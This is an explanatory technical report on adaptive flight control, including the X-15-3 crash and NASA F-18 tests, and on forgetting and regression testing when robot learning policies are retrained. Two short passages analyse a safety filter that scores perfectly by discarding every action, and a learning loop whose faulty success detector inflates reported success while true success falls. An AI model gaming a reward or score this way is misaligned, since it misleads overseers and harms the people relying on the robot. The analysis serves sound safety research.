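With σ = 0.01, k settles near 2.9. But the leak continues even when the gain is correct. If the sensor is perfect and the machine is standing still, k slowly falls below 1, the machine starts to drift, and the growing error raises k again. After a series of slow swings, the machine comes to rest about 0.03 from its target, whereas the original law would have brought it to the target exactly. Burken and colleagues name two well-known versions of this remedy, the σ-modification shown here and the e₁-modification, in which the leak shrinks with the error.

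A ceiling on the gain k limits it whatever the sensor reads. With a ceiling of 10, k reaches 10 in about 40 minutes and stays there. To choose the ceiling, however, the designer needs some of the knowledge that adaptation was supposed to make unnecessary. If cold oil doubled both actuator lags to 0.1 seconds, the loop would become unstable at a gain of about 16, and a ceiling of 20 would no longer protect it. A ceiling of 3 would be safe whether or not the oil was cold, but if a heavier load raised a to 4, the controller could not stabilise the machine.

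Engineers can also freeze the gain once it has settled. A controller frozen after one minute, at k = 3.6, has a gain margin of 10, and engineers can test it like any fixed controller. It no longer adapts to wear or a new load, so a person or a rule has to decide when to switch adaptation back on. Freezing the gain at the wrong moment can also preserve a bad value.

None of these measures corrects the offset, which requires recalibrating the sensor. The bound helps whoever has to approve the robot because it holds whatever causes the drift, including causes nobody has listed. It also limits the set of possible controllers, so testers can try the controller at both ends of the permitted range, and at points in between, before the robot goes into service. These tests do not prove that every rapid movement within the range is safe.

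### The objection about unmodelled dynamics

The drift example is a simple case of a problem that nearly discredited adaptive control in the 1980s. Charles Rohrs and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presented the problem in 1982 and published the full version in 1985. They took a plant (the machine under control) that a designer would model as 2/(s + 1), a simple first-order response. The real plant also contained a fast, well-damped part, 229/(s² + 30s + 229), that the model left out. Designers normally ignore a part this mild, and an ordinary controller with a moderate gain still works. But a feedback gain above about 17 makes this plant unstable, and the standard update laws had no mechanism to keep the gain below that limit.

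Rohrs and his colleagues found two ways for the gain to reach that level. One is a command that contains an oscillation near 16 radians per second. At that frequency the real plant's output is half a cycle out of step with its input, so the update law changes the gains in the wrong direction. The other is a disturbance in the measured output at any frequency, including a constant offset (zero frequency). They concluded that engineers could not trust the published algorithms on real machines, because every machine has some dynamics that its model omits.

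Karl Johan Åström, a Swedish control theorist, replied in 1983 that the instabilities came from poor conditions for adaptation. If the commands vary enough at low frequencies, where the simple model is accurate, the gains settle at sensible values. Engineers call such variation persistent excitation. It requires the robot to keep moving in an informative way, which is awkward for one whose task is to hold still. The command to the machine in the drift example stays at zero, which reduces the update law to γy², and that can only raise the gain. With a varying command, the full law, γxe, would apply, and it can also lower the gain.

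Other researchers changed the update law. Petros Ioannou and Petar Kokotović proposed the σ-modification, and Kumpati Narendra and Anuradha Annaswamy proposed the e₁-modification. In 2013 Annaswamy and three colleagues re-examined Rohrs's plant and argued that bounding the gains is enough to keep it stable.

These replies answer the claim that adaptive control is unusable, but the criticism of the original laws still holds, because each reply depends on an extra condition or an extra term. The designer also has to know something about what the model leaves out, such as how fast the neglected lags are or how large a disturbance can get. The modified laws have a sound basis where engineers can measure these things, but engineers who have to guess still face the problem that Rohrs described.

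A damaged aircraft's controller must adapt within seconds, which requires a large γ. Burken and colleagues explain that fast adaptation can cause high-frequency oscillations, which excite the unmodelled dynamics. They add a damping term that acts more strongly when the aircraft is moving a lot. With this change, the proof shows only that the error stays within a bound, not that it goes to zero. In their simulations, the controller coped with a shift in the centre of gravity and with a jammed stabilator, one of the movable surfaces at the tail. However, the simulated pilot followed a fixed script of stick movements, so the runs could not show how a person and an adapting controller affect each other.

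### The loss of the X-15-3

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams of the US Air Force died when his rocket plane, the X-15-3, broke up during its descent. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the only aerospace flight accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. Adaptation was one of several factors, and the order of events helps show how much it contributed.

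The plane's controller, the Honeywell MH-96, came before the stability proofs and used a different principle. It compared the plane's rotation with a desired response and multiplied the difference by a variable gain. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, describes how it set that gain. A filter picked out movement in the controller's output at the frequencies where instability would first appear, around half a cycle per second in the paper's reconstruction. The MH-96 raised the gain while this movement was below a threshold and lowered it when the movement went above, so the gain stayed as close to the edge of instability as the system could keep it.

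The method worked well for years. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 at least as good as its two sister planes with ordinary controllers, especially during re-entry. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, trace most of the pilots' complaints to the way the system translated stick movements into rates of rotation, not to the adaptation. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), pilots generally did not notice when a component failed, partly because the gain rose to compensate. This compensation helped the pilots in the short term, but it also removed a warning that the system had lost part of its reserve.

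Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give the clock times of the last flight.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | A B-52 releases the X-15-3 at 45,000 feet |
| 10:31:07 | Arcing in the motor of a wingtip experiment disturbs the plane's electrical system, and continues to do so until 10:33:53 |
| 10:31:28 | Adams reports warning lights for the flight-data computer and the instruments |
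| 10:31:34 | He switches his main attitude display to its precision mode |
| 10:31:40 | He begins a planned rocking of the wings, which goes beyond the specified angles; the nose starts to drift to the right |
| 10:32:28 | He reports that the pitch and roll dampers have dropped out |
| 10:33:05 | Just past the top of the climb, he takes direct control of the small steering rockets with the left-hand stick |
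| 10:33:39 | He reports that the plane feels "squirrelly" |
| 10:34:01 | He reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The plane comes out of the spin into an inverted dive |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 begins to drive the control surfaces back and forth |
| 10:34:54 | The plane begins to break up |

The electrical fault started the sequence. Nobody had tested the experiment's motor under flight conditions, because the programme did not require such tests for equipment it did not regard as critical to flight. Barshi and colleagues conclude that Adams had no reliable control during the disturbance.

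The display made it harder for Adams to notice and correct the drift. The instrument had a precision mode, which pilots used only occasionally, in which the same needle had a different meaning. His movements of the left-hand stick were consistent with reading the instrument in its normal mode, so he may have been steering the wrong way. He had no backup source of attitude information at that height. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, likewise connect the failures of power, flight control and instruments with his decisions.

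Ground controllers had evidence of trouble from 10:31:07, when their incoming data became erratic, yet at 10:33:01 they told Adams that his heading was "real good". Barshi and colleagues believe that the plane would very likely have survived if the controllers had ended the mission when they saw clear signs of malfunction. They put more weight on Adams's extremely high workload than on vertigo, to which the original investigators suggested he was prone. They found no evidence that disorientation affected his flying during the boost phase or the experimental manoeuvres. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports that the investigation board recommended installing a heading indicator in the control room and screening pilots for vertigo.

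The adaptive controller did the most damage in the last 17 seconds. By then Adams had come out of the spin. The MH-96 went into a limit cycle, an oscillation that neither grows nor dies away, and moved the control surfaces to the ends of their travel at their top speed of 26 degrees per second. The loads from this oscillation destroyed the plane. Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to do this when its gain was near the maximum. High in the atmosphere, where the control surfaces have little air to push against, a system that raises its gain until something oscillates tends towards that maximum. The same gain is far too strong once the plane falls back into denser air. Adams should have switched the MH-96 off when he took the left-hand stick, but he apparently forgot, and relying on an overloaded pilot to remember a switch is itself a weakness in the design. Barshi and colleagues think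 that switching it off would probably have prevented the limit cycle.

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the flight, representing the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one of the two combined pitch and roll surfaces. With their model of the MH-96, the simulated plane drifted in heading, spun, dived and went into a limit cycle. With a modern adaptive controller, it completed the mission. The modern controller uses the known limits of its actuators to calculate how much of the tracking error those limits cause, and adapts only to the rest. The three researchers make the bolder claim that every X-15 flight would have ended safely with such a controller.

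The simulation supports a narrower conclusion, that the modern controller can handle a fault that the model of the old one cannot. The 80% loss is an assumption, chosen because the disturbance could have caused it. The simulated pilot is a simple control loop that follows the planned path, so it cannot misread a display or forget a switch. The model also did not reproduce the excessive rocking of the wings or the recovery from the spin. In a later article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) describe the aim more cautiously, as understanding how events might have led to the crash.

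### NASA's tests of simple and complex adaptive controllers

More than four decades after the accident, NASA tested adaptive controllers on a modified F-18 to find out how much complexity was worthwhile. *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*, by Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues, reports the tests in which the aircraft's damping, its natural resistance to rotation, was reduced. *Handling Qualities of Model Reference Adaptive Controllers with Varying Complexity*, by Schaefer, Hanson and colleagues, reports the tests in which movement in roll disturbed pitch, or movement in pitch disturbed roll.

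The baseline was a fixed controller that used tables of the aircraft's aerodynamics to calculate how far to move each surface. The researchers added three adaptive controllers to it, one at a time. The simple version had effectively one adaptive gain each for pitch and roll, and a basic update law like the one given earlier. The damped version kept these gains and added normalisation, which slows adaptation during large movements, and the damping term that Burken and colleagues had tried in simulation. The full version also estimated outside disturbances, using one more adaptive number per axis.

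The researchers produced most of the failures in software, so the aircraft remained sound. They cut the damping in pitch by 80% and in roll by 117%, which turned resistance to rolling into a tendency to roll further. In other flights, moving the stick sideways also pitched the nose, or the left stabilator stayed fixed. At the test speed and an altitude of 25,000 feet, no unexpected movement of the control surfaces could overstress the aircraft, and the pilot had room to recover. Two or three pilots flew most conditions, following or tracking another aircraft, and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is best and 10 is worst.

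With no failure present, adaptation could only do harm or make no difference. The simple and damped controllers kept the aircraft in the satisfactory range, but the full controller received a rating of 5 when the pilot had to swing quickly onto a target. Its estimate of outside disturbances responded to the pilot's own commands, so the aircraft became less predictable and the pilot overshot the target. This was a regression, because the baseline handled the same task well.

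With reduced damping, all three adaptive controllers improved the ratings more for moving onto a target than for holding it. Extra complexity made little difference in pitch, but in roll the full controller restored satisfactory handling in the holding task. In the tests where sideways stick movement also pitched the nose, ratings generally improved with each step in complexity. In the holding task, pilots rated the failed aircraft with the full controller the same as the healthy aircraft with the baseline controller. In the tests with a fixed stabilator, the adaptive controllers reduced tracking errors, but one of the two pilots gave every controller the same rating in the holding task.

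The most serious event resembled the drift example, but it happened in real flight. One pilot was flying behind another aircraft with the roll failure switched on and the damped controller active. The adaptive gain had reached the value that cancelled the failure. The test aircraft then came too close, and the vortex from the leading aircraft's wingtip pushed steadily on one wing. This gave the roll error a constant bias, like the sensor offset. Whenever the aircraft rolled in the same direction as the bias, the update law moved the gain the wrong way. The first time this happened, the gain went towards zero, which brought the failure back. About two seconds later it moved to the opposite of its correct value, which doubled the failure, and the aircraft went into a severe roll oscillation as the pilot tried to correct it.

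Hanson and colleagues credit the controller's existing damping term with limiting the gain in a milder event of the same kind, but it was not enough here. Normalisation also played a part in the milder event, because it slowed adaptation during large movements and so concentrated the changes in the moments when the roll rate was near zero. The researchers recommend a high-pass filter, which they had already used successfully in pitch, to remove steady signals before they reach the update law. However, the filter also prevents the controller from adapting to a real steady error.

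Tracking error, the usual measure of success, would not have revealed the problem. When the pilot repeated the task, the damped controller had the lowest tracking error of any controller while he moved onto the target, but the worst ratings of the three adaptive controllers. He flew it more gently than the others, possibly because of what had just happened. Schaefer and colleagues also found cases in which the error fell but the ratings did not improve.

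The researchers estimate that the adaptive controllers improved performance by roughly 50% with only two to four adaptive numbers. This figure is specific to their tests, which used few pilots, a single speed and altitude, and failures chosen in advance. The simple controller gave a modest improvement and no serious side effects in flight, although in earlier simulations it had adapted too far and become unstable under rapid commands. At the time of the tests, the US Federal Aviation Administration had not certified any adaptive controller for commercial aircraft. Schaefer and colleagues expect the first adaptive gain to add the most testing effort, because it turns a fixed controller into one that changes in flight.

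## What retraining and learning from experience can damage

The adaptive controllers on NASA's F-18 had only a few adjustable numbers, so engineers could watch how each one changed. A learned policy can have billions of weights, and retraining may change all of them at once. The retrained policy may do its new task well but fail at an old one that nobody meant to change.

### Why one correction changes other behaviour

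A neural network doesn't keep each task in its own compartment. It computes every output from the same weights, so a change that corrects the robot in one situation also alters what it does in others. An invented policy with only two weights is enough to show this. Suppose it sets the gripping force in newtons as

F = w₁s + w₂h,

where s is an object's size and h its stiffness, both between 0 and 1. Both weights start at 10. The robot keeps dropping a steel bottle, which needs 30 newtons, so an engineer trains the policy on the bottle alone. Standard training changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the output, which here raises both weights to 15.

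| Object | s | h | Force before | After training on the bottle | After training on bottle and cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel bottle | 1 | 1 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Paper cup | 1 | 0.5 | 15 | 22.5 | 15 |
| Sponge | 1 | 0 | 10 | 15 | 0 |

If the cup collapses above 20 newtons, the retrained robot crushes it, although no cup appeared in the training data. The engineer can add the cup to the data and train again until both forces are right. The weights then become 0 and 30, and the robot drops the sponge.

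The same thing happens in a large network. A small training step that corrects an error e in situation A changes the output in situation B by

−ηe (g_A · g_B),

where η is the step size and g lists how strongly each weight affects the output in that situation. For the bottle, g is (1, 1), and for the cup it is (1, 0.5). Their product is 1.5, compared with 2 for the bottle with itself, so the cup gets three quarters of the bottle's correction.

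Large networks have more room to learn new tasks without disturbing earlier knowledge. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, note that two random directions in a space with very many dimensions are almost at right angles, so their dot product is nearly zero. On a scale from 0 to 1, they measured interference of 0.02 between new training and earlier knowledge in a large pretrained robot model, and 0.16 in a policy with 12 million weights. But many of a robot's tasks involve the same objects and movements, so they don't correspond to random directions. The same large model forgot most of its skills when the researchers trained it by a different method.

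Engineers can't find these side effects by reading the new weights. A retrained skill "carries no changelog", as Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) write in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*. Their results also depended heavily on the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run. With a single training method, the peak success rate on a long simulated task ranged from 23.3% to 73.3% across seeds. Repeating a training run with the same code but a different seed can therefore produce a robot with different faults.

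### Forgetting on real robots

Forgetting is the loss of performance on an old task after training on new ones. Researchers calculate it in different ways. *Towards Human-like Physical Intelligence* (2026) takes the policy's best success rate on the old task and subtracts the final one. *CLARE* (Römer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes the success rate just after the robot learned the task and subtracts the average of all later rates. If a robot's success rate on a task goes from 90% to 60% and back up to 80%, the forgetting is 10 points by the first measure and 20 by the second. A negative value means that performance on the old task improved.

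Römer and colleagues measured forgetting on a real robot arm that learned five tasks in a fixed order: put a bowl on a plate, stack a bowl on three others, put a moka pot on a stove, close a drawer, and put a Lego block in the drawer and close it. After each stage, they gave the arm ten attempts at every task it had learned so far.

When the researchers retrained the whole network on each new task, the arm succeeded 68% of the time on tasks it had just learned, but its success rate on earlier tasks fell by 80 points on average. These figures imply that it later succeeded at most about 5% of the time on the first four tasks. The researchers also tested replay, which mixes stored data from old tasks into the new training. Their own method, CLARE, leaves the original network unchanged and adds small separate modules. The table gives success rates just after the arm learned each task and after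 it had learned all five.

| Task | Replay: just learned | Replay: at the end | CLARE: just learned | CLARE: at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl on plate | 100% | 60% | 100% | 90% |
| Stack bowls | 70% | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Moka pot | 20% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Close drawer | 80% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Lego in drawer | 30% | 30% | 50% | 50% |

With ten attempts per entry, one extra failure changes a rate by ten percentage points, so many of the small differences may be due to chance. The collapse under full retraining is much too large to be explained by chance.

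Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, found similar losses in ten real tasks, five with one arm and five with two. They used the π0.5 model and scored each task from 0 to 100, with partial credit for each completed step. Policies trained separately for each one-arm task averaged 86.9. A single policy that learned the five tasks in sequence, without replay, averaged 31.4 at the end. It scored 0 for hanging a cup, compared with 97.5 for the policy trained on that task alone. On the two-arm tasks, the policy trained in sequence averaged 38.3, compared with 88.0 for the separately trained policies. The policy did well on whichever task it had learned last, so testing only the newest skill would have missed the losses. The researchers do not report how many trials each score is based on.

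A robot may still retain a skill it appears to have forgotten. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) describes simulated robots that seemed to have lost a task but recovered it after a few training steps. This makes the loss easier for the maker to repair once someone notices it, but a robot working in a warehouse can't do the task until it is retrained.

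A forgetting score can also be low because the robot rarely succeeded at the task to begin with. In the real-arm experiment, the arm had moved the moka pot in only two of ten attempts, so its success rate on that task could not fall by more than 20 percentage points. Forgetting scores are therefore hard to interpret without the success rates used to calculate them.

### How an average hides regressions

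Suppose a maker tests two versions of a robot's program on the same 1,000 scenarios, and the baseline passes 950. The new version fixes 40 of the 50 failures but fails 30 scenarios that the baseline passed, so the success rate rises from 95% to 96%. Even that improvement is uncertain. If each changed result were equally likely to be a fix or a new failure, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time.

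The count also gives every scenario equal weight, however often it occurs. If each of the 40 scenarios the update fixed arises once a year for each robot, and each of the 30 it broke arises once a month, then in a fleet of 1,000 robots the update prevents 40,000 failures a year and causes 360,000.

Zhu and colleagues' results show that a small drop in the average can include a large loss on one task. They also trained a single policy on all five one-arm tasks together, a method often recommended for preventing forgetting. Its average was 82.6, only 4.3 points below that of the separately trained policies. But it scored 33.3 on pressing a button, compared with 100 for separate training, and 92 on folding a towel, compared with 52. In CLARE's results, the average forgetting was −2.9 points, a slight improvement overall, but the first task dropped from ten successes in ten attempts to eight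 after the next round of training. That drop may be due to chance, but the average would be the same if it were a real loss.

Even when results are broken down by task, forgetting can go undetected if every test takes place under the same conditions. Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, trained π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on four sets of ten simulated tasks, using replay. In the standard scenes, forgetting was close to zero in all four sets, between −3.6 and 2.6 points. When they tested each version on the same tasks with one thing changed, such as the lighting, the camera position, the layout of the objects or the robot's starting pose, forgetting averaged between 40 and 48 points in three of the sets and 16 in the hardest one. Success often fell to about zero after the policy had trained on only one or two further tasks.

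The stored data came only from standard scenes, which probably explains the result. Replay kept the policy accurate only where it had examples, as with the cup and the sponge. The researchers found that the network still held information about where the objects were, but a decoder fitted to the standard scenes could no longer read it. They tested only one model with one random seed and one replay method, so the size of the loss may differ in other setups. The experiment nevertheless shows that a robot can score well on all its old tasks after losing most of its tolerance for change.

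### How a fault spreads through a learning loop

Retraining on a fixed set of recordings can damage a policy once, but the damage can grow with each release when robots also supply the data for the next version. The robots record their attempts and what happened, and a person or a program judges each attempt. The maker trains a shared model on the results and sends it to every robot. The robots then record their new behaviour for the next round of training.

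Retraining can introduce faults in several ways. If someone knocks a robot's camera a centimetre to the left, the robot's logs will pair correct arm movements with wrong object positions, and a robot trained on those logs will learn the error. A success detector, the program that labels each attempt a success or a failure, may record a light touch as a firm hold. The reward, the score that training is meant to raise, may leave out something people care about.

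Qin and colleagues reported making a mistake of this last kind. They built a filter that discards dangerous actions and scored it by how many rule violations it removed. The filter removed 98 to 100% of them on five of six simulated tasks, but it did so by discarding the robot's entire action on most steps, so the robot completed no tasks. The researchers used the score only to evaluate the filter, but a learning robot rewarded with the same score could get a perfect result by standing still.

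*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* warns that training can reinforce an error in judging success, which the robot then carries out on real hardware. A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose a fleet picks things up with either a firm grip, which holds 90% of the time, or a light one, which holds 60% of the time. At first, 10% of grips are light. In each round, the maker trains the next version to copy the attempts that the detector accepted. The ratio of light to firm grips is then multiplied by

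(share of light grips accepted) / (share of firm grips accepted).

With a correct detector, this factor is 0.6/0.9, and after ten rounds only 0.2% of grips are light. If the detector instead accepts every light grip, whether or not it holds, the factor becomes 1/0.9, so the ratio grows by 11% per round.

| Training rounds | Light grips | Success according to the detector | True success |
|---|---|---|---|
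| 0 | 10% | 91% | 87% |
| 10 | 24% | 92% | 83% |
| 20 | 48% | 95% | 76% |
| 30 | 72% | 97% | 68% |

With each release, the reported success rate rises and the robots drop more objects. The figures are invented and the model is crude, since real training changes many things at once. But the direction of the change depends only on which behaviour the detector favours, so collecting more data with the same detector would not correct it.

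If only one robot in a hundred has the faulty detector, the outcome depends on whether the fleet pools its data. If the faulty robot trains only on its own data, it goes through all the changes shown in the table. With pooled data, the detectors together accept 60.4% of light grips, far below 90%, so training removes the light grip as it should. In this example, more than three quarters of the fleet would need the fault before the shared model went wrong.

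Pooling data therefore protects robots from an error that only one of them makes, as long as the others supply data that contradict it. It does not help if the faulty robot is the only one that handles glass vials, because no other robot has data on them. It also does not help if the detector is part of the shared software, because every robot then makes the same mistake.

A shared fault is also harder to notice. One robot that drops too many objects stands out from its neighbours, but if they all get worse together, there is no healthy robot for comparison. Somebody has to measure the outcome another way, such as by counting damaged goods, and by then the harm may be large. If each robot makes 100 grips a day, the decline in the table means about 19 extra drops a day for a single robot and about 19,000 for a fleet of 1,000.

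Restoring the old model doesn't remove the false labels from the logs, so the next training run can bring the fault back. Other models may also have inherited the fault. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* describes RoboCat, a system in which a policy adapted to one task generates training data for the next general model. The review also cites a 2025 finding by Mirchandani and colleagues that data that robots collect on their own often bring only modest gains, which level off and can reverse.

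### What robots change after deployment

The review sorts changes by where the robot stores what it has learned, using the example of an arm that keeps missing a grasp. The fault may be in the policy, which never produces the right recovery movement. It may be in the world model, a learned simulator that predicts the effect of an action and may misclassify a light touch as a stable hold. The robot may also have recovered from the same failure before without saving what worked, in which case it needs external knowledge, such as a stored program it can reuse. Finally, the robot may keep choosing the wrong kind of repair. The change needed then is to the learning procedure, the rules for collecting attempts, judging them and turning them into updates.

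Some of these changes are harder to reverse than others. An engineer can read a stored program, compare it with the previous one and delete it. Qin and colleagues make this point about two recent systems that improve by rewriting programs or adding to a written memory. Policies and world models are sets of weights, and a maker can restore an old copy exactly, but that copy may no longer suit a workplace that has changed since. A change to the learning procedure is probably the hardest to undo, because restoring the old procedure leaves in place every model the new one produced.

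Nguyen and colleagues report a trend towards small, removable modules, which make it easier to undo a bad change but not to recognise one. Their survey also finds that the checking of changes is gradually moving from people to world models, which can test a candidate in simulation and so reduce the number of trials on real hardware. But if the world model learned from the same logs as the policy, it may contain the same error and miss the fault in a change.

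Nguyen and colleagues find no existing system that explicitly enforces a rule against updates that reduce a safety-critical skill, such as stopping for a person. They also find that current safeguards mostly don't account for changes to the robot's body, such as wear, a new calibration or a replaced part. The survey is broad, and a company might enforce such a rule without publishing it. Still, a maker can't assume that a published method for continual learning includes this protection.

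The survey argues that forgetting is sometimes useful, too. A robot should stop reaching for a shelf that staff removed last year, and one that never forgets anything will adapt badly. Its designers therefore have to decide in advance which skills it may lose. The survey's proposed measures include separate rates for forgetting and for safety regressions. A team that tracks both can distinguish a robot that has forgotten an old shelf from one that no longer stops for people.

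### How well the remedies work

Replay, which keeps some old data in the training mix, has the best record of the simple remedies. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* reports that, in one simulated series of ten tasks, π0 lost 69.6 points to forgetting without protection and no measurable amount when 20% of the old data was kept. With only 2% kept, large pretrained models lost roughly 10 to 20 points, and small networks trained from scratch lost 40 to 50. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on real robot arms, replay raised the final average from 31.4 to 97.2 in the one-arm tasks and from 38.3 to 97.2 in the two-arm tasks.

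These results depended on how much old data the researchers replayed and from which tasks. When Zhu and colleagues drew only 5% of the training batches from old data, performance on old tasks fell by 21.1 points on average. It rose slightly at 20% and more at 50%, but at 50% the policy learned new tasks less well. The 20% setting failed when one-arm and two-arm tasks alternated, because training on one-arm tasks taught the network to suppress the output for the idle arm. The researchers raised the share to 30% and replayed two-arm recordings twice as often as one-arm ones, which reduced the average loss to 2.7 points.

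The researchers also had to keep the scale of the network's output fixed. A policy usually produces numbers in a standard range, which other software converts into movements. If an output of 0.5 means 5 centimetres under the old conversion and 2 centimetres under the new one, the robot will move the wrong distance even if the network's weights haven't changed. Performance was worse when the researchers let the conversion vary from task to task.

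Römer and colleagues had less success with replay. Their real arm's performance on earlier tasks still fell by 17.1 points on average, and in a simulated series of 40 tasks the loss was 23 points. Their network had about 200 million weights, compared with 2.7 billion for π0.5, and had been pretrained on far less data. Its smaller size and lighter pretraining probably explain much of the gap, but the tasks, scoring and replay settings also differed. They add that storage limits or privacy may prevent a maker from keeping old data. Ruiz and colleagues' results show that replay also does not protect behaviour that is missing from the stored data.

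Limiting how far each update can move the important weights has worked poorly. Elastic weight consolidation estimates how much each weight matters to earlier tasks and penalises changes to those that matter most. In the same simulated series with π0, it reduced forgetting only from 69.6 to 60.8 points. With GR00T N1.5, a robot model from NVIDIA, forgetting rose slightly, from 75.2 to 76.6. The penalty can also hold back new learning. In one set of Hu and colleagues' simulated tasks, policies averaged 66.1% with the penalty and 81.2% without it.

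Small adapters also limit an update, by reducing how many numbers training adjusts. The usual kind, low-rank adaptation, replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA and trains only the thin matrices B and A. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a rank of 16, training adjusts 32,000 numbers instead of a million. But the product BA can still alter all million weights. When Römer and colleagues merged each adapter into the network after training, forgetting on their real robot arm was 76.9 points, only slightly less than the 80.0 with full retraining.

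Hu and colleagues got very different results with merged adapters. Their simulated robots learned by reinforcement, trying actions and being rewarded for success, and they forgot less than 2 points in nearly every test. The researchers explain that reinforcement can only shift probability among actions the policy already tries, so it changes the policy gradually, while copying demonstrations can push it abruptly towards actions it would almost never have chosen. When they replaced reinforcement with copying, forgetting rose from 0.3 to 78.7 points. Removing the adapters instead raised it to 40.9, and a small network used in place of the large one also lost its earlier abilities.

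The method therefore needs all three parts, and its reinforcement step requires many failed attempts. These are harmless in simulation, but on a real robot they take time, wear out parts and may break things. Hu and colleagues also gave each task its own camera position or lighting and still found almost no forgetting, but they tested each task under the same conditions in which the robot had learned it. Ruiz and colleagues changed the conditions afterwards, so the two results don't conflict.

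CLARE forgot the least of the four methods that Römer and colleagues tried on their real robot arm. It freezes the original network and gives new tasks their own adapters, which it keeps separate. For each task, a small network learns to reproduce the main network's internal signals during that task. A router then picks the adapter whose small network reproduces the current signals most accurately. Each new task adds about 2% to the memory the robot needs, and the routing takes less than 3 milliseconds.

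The robot's behaviour can still change when the weights are frozen, because every new task gives the router another adapter that it may choose by mistake in an old situation. The rule also always picks an adapter, even when the scene resembles none of the tasks. Römer and colleagues did not test how the router copes with the kinds of change that made replay fail in Ruiz and colleagues' experiment.

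Qin and colleagues took separation further and made each skill a learned module with its own weights and version number. A fixed planner decides which module to use. If the robot starts to behave differently, engineers know that a module must have changed, and they can look up which one. However, a module can still interfere with the next one through the state in which it leaves the robot. In one experiment, four modules took turns on a timer. The robot stayed at the goal position until the end in only 2.3% of the episodes in which it got there, compared with 73.4% for a single policy with the same training budget. It held its position more often once the researchers restored a rule that ends a module when its work is done.

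The researchers also built a gate that compares each retrained module with the version in use. It rejected all twelve faulty versions they had planted, although they note that its calibration nearly guaranteed this. It also rejected 22.5% of the sound candidates, which a maker would have to discard or retest. When the researchers let the faulty versions through, a separate detector for drops in performance caught nine of the twelve. The three it missed all came from the same random seed.

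## Testing a change before release

In an invented example, a wheeled robot with an arm fetches parcels from warehouse shelves. It often drops parcels in glossy wrapping because the network that finds parcels in the camera image locates their edges inaccurately. The maker retrains this network on pictures of glossy parcels and wants to send the new version to a thousand robots. Engineers first put it through a series of tests, starting with those that need only documents and stored data and finishing with real robots on a closed site.

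### Impact analysis

Engineers use impact analysis to find out what a change could affect. They list every difference between the baseline and the new version, including any changes to libraries and settings. They then trace which components use the output of the changed parts, and which share a processor or memory with them. For the parcel network, one obvious example is the component that plans grasps. They might also find that the base uses the same network to detect parcels lying in the aisle, so a change meant for the arm could alter where the robot drives. From this analysis, they list the earlier test results that may no longer hold.

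*Addressing Components' Evolvement and Execution Behavior to Measure Component-Based Software Reliability* puts this into a formula. It treats a program as a set of paths, each using certain components, and computes the overall reliability as

R = p₁R₁ + p₂R₂ + … + p_mR_m,

where p is the share of jobs that follow a path and R is the chance that the path works. An update to one component affects some paths and not others, so engineers can save time by measuring only the affected ones again.

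This saving is safe only if the share of parcels sent to each grasp stays the same. Suppose 90% of parcels go through a normal grasp that works 99.9% of the time, and 10% go through a two-step grasp for awkward parcels that works 95% of the time. The robot then fails on 0.6% of parcels. If the new network classifies 30% of parcels as awkward, the failure rate rises to 1.6%. Testing each grasp separately would not reveal this increase, because neither grasp has become less reliable.

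Impact analysis also misses any dependency that nobody recorded. For a retrained network, it can show which other components to test, but not the situations in which the network itself will behave differently.

Teams rarely have time to repeat every test, so they rank the risks. A common method multiplies three scores, for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. In *We know how to build smarter robots*, Kolhar (2026), a test engineer at the humanoid maker Figure who writes in a personal capacity, points out a flaw in this method. A catastrophic failure (10 × 1 × 1) gets the same score as a mild one that is hard to detect (1 × 1 × 10). A team that tests in order of this score may therefore leave the most important test until last, or drop it.

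### The regression suite

A regression suite is a fixed set of scenarios that engineers run on every new version. Each scenario has a starting situation and a condition for passing. Some come from the robot's requirements and some from ordinary jobs. Others reproduce past faults, so that engineers will notice if a repaired fault returns.

"The parcel arrives" is too weak a condition for passing a test, because a robot can deliver a parcel after pushing a worker's arm aside. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that a completion rate mixes safe successes with unsafe ones. A better condition also limits contact force and sets a minimum distance from people.

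A conventional program usually gives the same result every time, so one run per scenario may be enough, but a learned policy can succeed nine times and fail the tenth. Suppose an update lowers the success rate in one scenario from 99% to 90%. A single run has only a 10% chance of showing a failure, and it takes 22 runs to raise that chance to 90%. But a scenario that still succeeds 99% of the time has a 20% chance of failing at least once in 22 runs. In a suite of 500 such scenarios, about 100 would raise a false alarm. Engineers can rerun the flagged scenarios many more times with both versions and judge them only on the new runs.

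Using a test suite too often makes it less informative. Suppose a team trains 20 candidate networks, each with a true success rate of 95%, and picks the one that scores best on 500 scenarios. The winner will typically score nearly 97% through luck alone. A team can avoid this by holding back some scenarios and running them only on the version it has chosen.

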